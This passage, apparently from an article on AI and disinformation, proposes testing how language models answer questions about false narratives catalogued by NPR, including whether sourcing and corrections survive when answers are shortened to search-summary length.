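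None of these audits tests the reply directly. A researcher could take one of NPR's false narratives and ask a model whether it is true, ask how Russian media present it, and request an article in a Russian outlet's voice. Readers who had not seen the prompts could then say what they believed had happened and whose view they had read. The researcher could also have a second model cut each answer to 50 words, about the length of a search summary, and repeat the test to see whether the source and the correction remained.
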